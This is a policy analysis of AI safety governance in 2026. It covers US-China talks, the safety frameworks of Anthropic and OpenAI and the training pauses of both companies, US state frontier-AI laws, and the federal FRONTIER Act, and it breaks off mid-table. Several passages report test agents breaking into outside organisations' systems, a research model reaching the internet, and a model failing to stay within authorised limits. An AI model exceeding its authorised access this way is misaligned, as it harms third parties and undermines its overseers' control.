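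Bessent reported a more specific understanding, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the governments did not include it in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that they have not explained how they would monitor compliance. Its subject is close to one on Koonin's list of narrow agreements, but a narrow promise can be as hard to verify as a broad one. An outside observer who sees a missile launch, for example, cannot tell whether a person or a machine made the decision.

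*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the agreed date for the next round of the dialogue, though it is unconfirmed whether the two sides met that day. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments took this up, they would be negotiating a moderate rule directly.

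Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, is less hopeful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests the modest results of September may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, because China is close enough to the leading American AI systems to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

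The incident channel also depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. An American official can't warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent if its developer hasn't reported the escape. These rules would therefore have to come before the agreement that is supposed to protect them. Once the channel was working, though, a government wanting to repeal its reporting rule would have to consider that its rival might stop sending warnings too.

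## Do AI companies keep safety commitments when rivals may not?

Developers promised to restrain themselves before any legislature required it. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise without a vote or a court case, so competition should weaken these promises sooner than it weakens laws. The record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival does without them, but both also stopped some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for others to do so.

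### The promises made at Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The rivals had jointly pledged to pause if necessary, but nobody would inspect them or punish a breach.

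Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count twelve companies that have published frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic. On that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had none by early 2026.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes stricter risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores cover what companies wrote, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

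*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly shown it was doing to meet a set of pledges from 2023. The average score was about half the available points, and the companies did worst on protecting model weights. Secrecy may explain some of that gap, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

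### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published the first such framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023. In version 2.2 (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability. If a model in training reached a level that required stricter security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training until that security was ready.

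Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations now include security strong enough to stop a capable government from stealing model weights. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

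This is very close to what the erosion view predicts, and Anthropic had made safety promises central to its public identity. The company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected rivals to be careless, before claiming that any had forced it to. In the trust game, a low estimate of the other side's caution is enough to produce this result. The main American developers had all signed the Seoul commitments, but nobody could check whether they kept them, and the joint promise evidently did not raise Anthropic's estimate enough.

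However, the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote to version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and the second version, of October 2024, widened it to roughly its later form. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals lagged, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

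Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of telling when a model has become dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not establish that the risk is high, and by the time a longer laboratory study ends, more powerful models are available. Some of the planned safeguards may also be beyond any single company. In a report, the research organisation RAND judged the strictest level of security for model weights to be "currently not possible". Even a company with no competitors might have regretted promising to pause until it reached that level, since the pause could have lasted indefinitely.

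Williams and Freund note that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

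That looks uncomfortably like the invented company that raised its limit from 10 to 20 when its new model scored 14. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and version 3.0 requires it to report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. Still, Anthropic no longer has to argue that the risk is acceptable. It may report that the risk is high and explain why it went ahead anyway.

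Anthropic's existing safeguards did not get weaker. It has used stricter protection against misuse for biological and chemical weapons since May 2025, and it committed to keeping that protection whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. That is a fair defence of the change, but it concedes much of the erosion argument.

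### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic would still delay its work. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means those that pass the new, higher research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
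| All competitors at that level can show strong safety | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The fourth row is not in the appendix but follows from what the other rows leave out. The first row has the same logic as the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader can be as careful as its lead allows. The second is a move in the trust game, and its condition gets harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. Suppose Anthropic thinks each rival is 90% likely to be careful, independently of the others. With four rivals, the chance that all of them are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds needed in the earlier example. With eight, it is 43%. Anthropic asks for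 "strong evidence" about every competitor and gives no number, but with many competitors the fourth row is likely to apply much of the time.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

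OpenAI had adopted its own clause about rivals in an April 2025 update to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that OpenAI would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. It also reported that the update had made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, to test models for their potential to spread disinformation.

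The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet once several companies have relaxed their safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first careless release creates a 5% chance of disaster and each later one adds one percentage point. Four more companies could each truthfully say that its own release raised the total only slightly, but together they would have raised it from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's old footnote used the same reasoning to allow weaker safeguards, on the ground that the extra risk from Anthropic itself would be small.

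Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI adopted its clause six months later, and Anthropic dropped the pause pledge ten months after that. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The sequence suggests a race to the bottom but does not yet prove one, because neither company has cited the other's wording as its reason.

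### The pauses of 2026

The written commitments alone would strongly favor the erosion view, but in the same year both companies held back work they could have continued.

OpenAI paused some training after discovering in July that test agents had reached outside systems. On 7 August it also said that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the incident, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did a significant number of other tasks involving Astra.

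Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller-scale training, evaluations and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August. It began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. This pause also covered only part of its training.

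OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October. During the pause, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a nearly finished product costs more than interrupting a training run, although OpenAI had a recent flagship model to sell in its place.

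Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different position. According to a September report by the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently refuse to coordinate with its rivals and still hold back a model it considers unsafe.

### What made the companies stop

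OpenAI said it slowed down because of the July incident, the preliminary evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its research. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This has some support, since Forlini notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached that level, so it appears to have kept a voluntary commitment when doing so was inconvenient. Forlini also reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

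But the commitment left OpenAI to decide which work was too risky to continue, what the new safeguards should be and when they were good enough. Some training of Astra continued under the stricter security.

None of the companies cited a rival's restraint as a reason to stop, which counts against the simplest version of the erosion view. But an AI agent that breaks into another firm's systems can harm its own developer through lost customers, investigations and lawsuits. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have a complaint. Unsurprisingly, no company has named liability as its reason for a pause, but the legal risk gave each of them a selfish reason to stop.

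The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents that caused it. OpenAI's announcement came three weeks after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and its title repeated a word from the statement's title. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to begin building tools for coordinating "this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Two months earlier, officials had asked the company to hold back a different model, so it had reason to think they might ask again.

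The pauses were also short. By Gan's formula, a rival's odds would have improved by less than 4% if OpenAI had stopped all its research for two weeks, and by about 3% if it had stopped for 11 days. OpenAI stopped only part of its work each time. A company might accept losses that small for its reputation alone. Anthropic's old pledge could have required it to wait for months or years while competitors overtook it. The companies therefore kept to brief restraint that protected them from an immediate danger, while Anthropic abandoned an open-ended commitment that would have mostly benefited other people.

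The new monitoring at OpenAI may be a better sign of commitment than the pauses. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. That expense continues every day, even after the public loses interest, and OpenAI could quietly save money by monitoring less. If the monitoring is still in place after a rival overtakes OpenAI, that will be stronger evidence that its safety commitments have not eroded than an 11-day pause just after a frightening incident.

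### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI chose what to disclose about its pauses, and no outside body measured how much training had stopped. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of changes that it had finished one set of evaluations three days later than its policy required, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The delay was trivial, but even small lapses matter when judging a company's conduct. Outsiders know about this one only because Anthropic disclosed it, and nobody knows how many promises other companies have missed without saying so.

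The number of cases is also small. Three developers account for almost everything known about pauses and delays in 2026, and the most detailed evidence concerns the two that publish most about their safety work. A company that never announces a commitment cannot publicly break one, so the record may make the more open companies look less reliable than the rest.

Outside evaluators with access to a company's records could correct some of this. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. We have no confirmation that either company has done so. The closest example is a pilot review of OpenAI by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which reported their findings on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses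 in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders with access did therefore find problems that the company had missed, but they did so in a pilot earlier in the year, not under the standing arrangement that the companies promised.

Anthropic's policy offers a useful standard for judging the pledge. Version 3.0 requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and in February none of Anthropic's models met that test. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on its business. They must also be free to publish their criticisms, apart from confidential information. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, has been able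 to request a review and must approve the reviewers. Evaluators working inside a company without such protections would learn more than the public does, but the company could dismiss them for disclosing what they learned.

New laws have changed how companies write their promises. California and the European Union now require safety frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI each meet these requirements in a separate document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Keeping the documents separate lets a company promise more than the law requires without fearing a penalty if it falls short, which probably makes it more willing to promise. It also leaves the most demanding commitments in documents that the company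 can rewrite on its own.

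## Have US state AI safety laws survived the pressure?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws, and all three laws still stand. Most of the setbacks came before any law took effect. One governor vetoed a strict bill, another signed a bill only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and Utah's legislature shelved a bill that the White House opposed.

### California's two attempts

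Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required outside audits, banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and created a state board to oversee frontier development. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

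He did not mention China. He rejected the claim that California had no role in the national security side of AI, and wrote that the state might well be right to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing.

Governor Newsom recruited experts to advise the state, and their final report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts how Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, then amended his SB 53 to follow the report. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

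SB 53 did not fix the flaw that Newsom had stressed most. Like SB 1047, it identifies frontier models by training computation, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature conceded in the bill that smaller developers' models might become dangerous and need another law. Newsom could answer that he now had the expert evidence he had asked for. But the two bills differed most in what they required of developers, which suggests that SB 1047's heavier duties mattered more to the veto than he implied in his veto message.

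| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final version) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
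| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

California legislators have also considered separate bills on AI audits. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state recognise private bodies that could certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

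### What New York cut and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that this version barred developers from releasing any model that they themselves determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

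Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated changes with lawmakers, which she signed into law in March 2026. The changes replaced most of the original text with California's and removed the ban on release. They also removed third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

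The rewrite also postponed the law by more than nine months. The original would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it on 19 December, or around 19 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), moved the date to 1 January 2027.

New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum is $1 million even for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to run the law, and large developers must pay the office's costs. This funding partly addresses Winter and Bullock's doubt that states can handle detailed reports, because the office's budget does not depend on general taxes. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York can tighten its law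 without another vote in the legislature.

Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

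These audits cover compliance and internal controls, not adequacy, so a company that loosened its own framework just before a release could still pass.

Illinois has also protected its audit requirement from a weak federal standard. All three states let developers meet at least some state duties by following federal rules that are equivalent or stricter. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois allows it for the whole law, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. Congress could still preempt the Illinois law.

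Newsom had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois used it as one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national compliance standard. New York gave up its strictest duty to join this group, but both later laws are stricter than California's in several ways, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Democrats govern all three states, though, so their example provides little evidence of whether Republican states would follow.

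### Utah under pressure from the White House

Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, was a test of that. It used California's thresholds and its 15-day deadline for incident reports. According to the Better Utah Institute, its additions included child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use, and double back pay for whistleblowers whose employers punished them. A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) backed the bill 8 to 0 on 27 January, with two members absent or not voting.

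On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda but does not explain why. The session ended without a final vote on the bill in the Utah House.

The memo can't have caused the first delay, because the dated record in PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* shows that the House put the bill on hold on 5 February, a week before the memo. Utah Public Radio (2026) instead places the memo just days before the House set the bill aside. The pressure had probably started by 5 February, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, reported that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward. A source told Axios that the officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

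Most state AI bills fail even without federal pressure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, roughly one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But HB 286 had unanimous support from its committee, and House Speaker Mike Schultz said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns. The White House therefore probably made a difference, though the bill might have failed anyway.

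The Utah case fits poorly with the view that moderate rules last because they cost companies little. The Utah Legislature (2026) expected HB 286 to bring a "medium increase in the regulatory burden", but a company covered by the bill would already have been doing most of the work for California, so stopping the bill saved it very little. The administration had a better reason than cost to oppose the bill. As Axios pointed out, similar laws in California and Utah could together have set a de facto national standard just as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption.

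Other Republican state lawmakers objected in a joint letter, reported in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), saying they were "deeply concerned" by officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon such bills. Fiefia has since won a seat in the state senate. But according to Pluribus News, an AI bill of rights backed by Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also stalled after the administration reportedly opposed it.

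### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado's 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it affected many ordinary businesses as well as developers. It was not a frontier safety law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. Governor Jared Polis signed a notice-based law to replace it on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled.

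A lawsuit can weaken a law without a verdict, because a state may prefer a narrower law to years of expensive uncertainty. The suits may have added to the pressure on Colorado's act, but the federal suit can't explain the whole retreat. The legislature had already postponed the act in August 2025, four months before President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

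Federal officials still dispute such laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the privacy group that criticised the replacement, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

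Connecticut resisted pressure from industry. The trade group CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and wrote to Governor Ned Lamont in May asking for a veto. It warned that the bill risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. A trade group's letter is much weaker pressure than a federal lawsuit or a phone call from the White House, so his decision doesn't show that Connecticut would have withstood what Utah and Colorado faced.

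### Is China the reason?

Competition with China is often not the main argument in opponents' submissions to governors or in governors' own documents. Newsom's message was mostly about drafting and evidence. Hochul wrote in her memo on signing the RAISE Act that the text was not specific enough, according to lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine. CCIA warned about the cost of complying with different state laws.

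Some opponents wrote about competition without naming a foreign rival. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, said SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and put the state's place as the global hub at "tremendous risk". That argument applies equally to companies moving to another US state, such as Texas.

The international argument was more prominent in Utah. According to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026), Utah's Republican leaders opposed laws on AI development because companies might move to countries with laxer laws. Fiefia replied that his bill did not regulate development and would only have companies explain their precautions and report incidents.

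Schultz gave a different reason, that states should not tell the federal government what to do about national security. California's law partly addresses this concern by excluding lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and letting developers redact published documents to protect national security. If security had been the administration's main worry about HB 286, it could have asked for similar wording. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, questioned the administration's sincerity for another reason. He told NPR that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had also pushed hardest to loosen controls on chip sales to China (KUER, 2026).

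The administration's wider case does rest on competition with China. According to Future Caucus, the White House argues that a patchwork of excessive state rules could handicap American innovation in that competition. So the fear of China reached the states mostly through the federal government. Governors can also leave their real reasons out of official letters, and one who feared losing companies might well prefer to criticize a bill's drafting.

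### The three tests so far

These cases do unevenly on the three tests of durability, and most have barely begun the third.

| Case | Does the text stay in force? | Has it stayed as strict? | Has conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | No known loosening, though it began much lighter than SB 1047 | Old promises are now binding, but there is little public evidence of effects |
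| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, but not yet in force | No, lawmakers cut and delayed it before it began | Too early to tell |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted, but not yet in force | No known loosening | Too early to tell |
| Utah, HB 286 | Never became law | Does not apply | No |
| Colorado, 2024 act | No, lawmakers replaced it | No | It never took effect |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Enacted in 2026 | No known loosening | Too early to tell |

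Of the three frontier laws, only SB 53 imposed duties that a developer could have broken by December 2026. In the law, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently. The law mainly adds liability. A large developer now risks a fine if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine.

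California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for any large developer, since a company needs at least $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, to count as one. In the two-developer game, a fine worked only if it was larger than the gain from cutting the safeguard. A company that expected to earn more than $1 million by skipping a promised test would therefore have to be deterred by something else, such as fines for several violations at once or damage to its reputation.

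SB 53 also requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does deception of the kind that the FRONTIER Act lists. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, but a developer would have to report a break-in of that kind only if it met one of these conditions. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadline speeds up reporting without covering more incidents.

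One earlier worry about thresholds is less serious here because all three states count the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, though not the computation a model uses when it answers. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass any change. No official can quietly raise the thresholds, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act would allow this.

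Little evidence about enforcement is public yet. California exempts incident reports and employees' warnings from its public records law, so outsiders cannot count them. From 1 January 2027, the state must publish anonymized yearly summaries of both. New York's first report is due from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. The Illinois audits will probably be the best test of developers' conduct, because an outside body must describe any material departure from the law. The audits do not begin until 2028, so Congress has more than a year to preempt them before any auditor publishes findings.

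## Can a national compromise pass in the United States and hold?

Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws without offering anything in return have failed. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht writes in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

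### What the White House did without Congress

President Trump then acted on his own. According to Broadband Breakfast, Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. Illinois still enacted the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months later. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

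In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks changed the discussion in Washington. According to Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), officials who had dismissed such dangers for months began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. The June executive order on voluntary model reviews put the National Security Agency in charge and focused the reviews on models' cyberattack abilities.

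The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Neither measure overrides state law, so developers still lack the single rulebook that many of them want.

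### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It divides frontier developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The table is based on the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
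| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass a yearly compliance audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Let a licensed verification organisation continually assess whether precautions are adequate |

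The FRONTIER Act's spending test closes one gap in the state laws. The heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue, so a laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in recent AI spending would escape them, but it would count as large under the federal bill. In the Office of Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said that tying coverage to investment spares smaller innovators the paperwork.

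Federal licensing could also make audits more independent. Bullock points out that developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, and he expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers the least trouble. Auditors would have a reason to be strict if a federal official could revoke their licences. The FRONTIER Act would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verification organisations are independent of the industry.

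A verifier who finds a developer's precautions inadequate must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if the danger is imminent. The sponsors' summary sets out no consequence for a less urgent failure, although the government could fine a developer whose framework fell below the federal minimum requirements. Bullock criticised a similar gap in the June draft, under which a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the auditor's advice. If the gap remains, a finding that precautions are inadequate will put a company's reputation at risk but won't necessarily change its plans.

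### How much the fines would hurt

Most violations would each carry a fine of up to $1 million per day. Such a violation would cost at most $365 million if it lasted a year. That is 7.3% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, the lower limit of the top tier, but only 0.73% for a company with $50 billion.

Suppose a very large developer promises six weeks of testing in its framework and then releases a model without any. If a court treated this as one violation lasting 42 days, the maximum fine would be $42 million. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about three days, and one with $50 billion in about seven hours. The fine would still be 42 times California's maximum for a single violation, and prosecutors could allege several violations. But a company that expected a large profit from launching before its rival might consider the fine an acceptable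 cost. A fixed maximum also becomes a weaker deterrent as companies grow, even if legislators never vote to change the law. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue would rise with the company's revenue.

Breaking an emergency order would be much riskier. The fine would be up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million per violation over the 90 days that a final order can last. That is 18% of annual revenue for the $5 billion company and 1.8% for the $50 billion one. Wilful violations would also be crimes, which may worry executives more than a fine that shareholders pay.

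### How the bargain changed

The FRONTIER Act came out of a trade between its two main sponsors. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted federal oversight. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She regarded preemption without a meaningful standard as just another moratorium.

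| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Any that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models | New duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only those weaker than the federal law |
| Outside checks | Every six months | Yearly, plus continual assessment of the largest developers | Also cover AI systems that help build new models |
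| Obernolte's support | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

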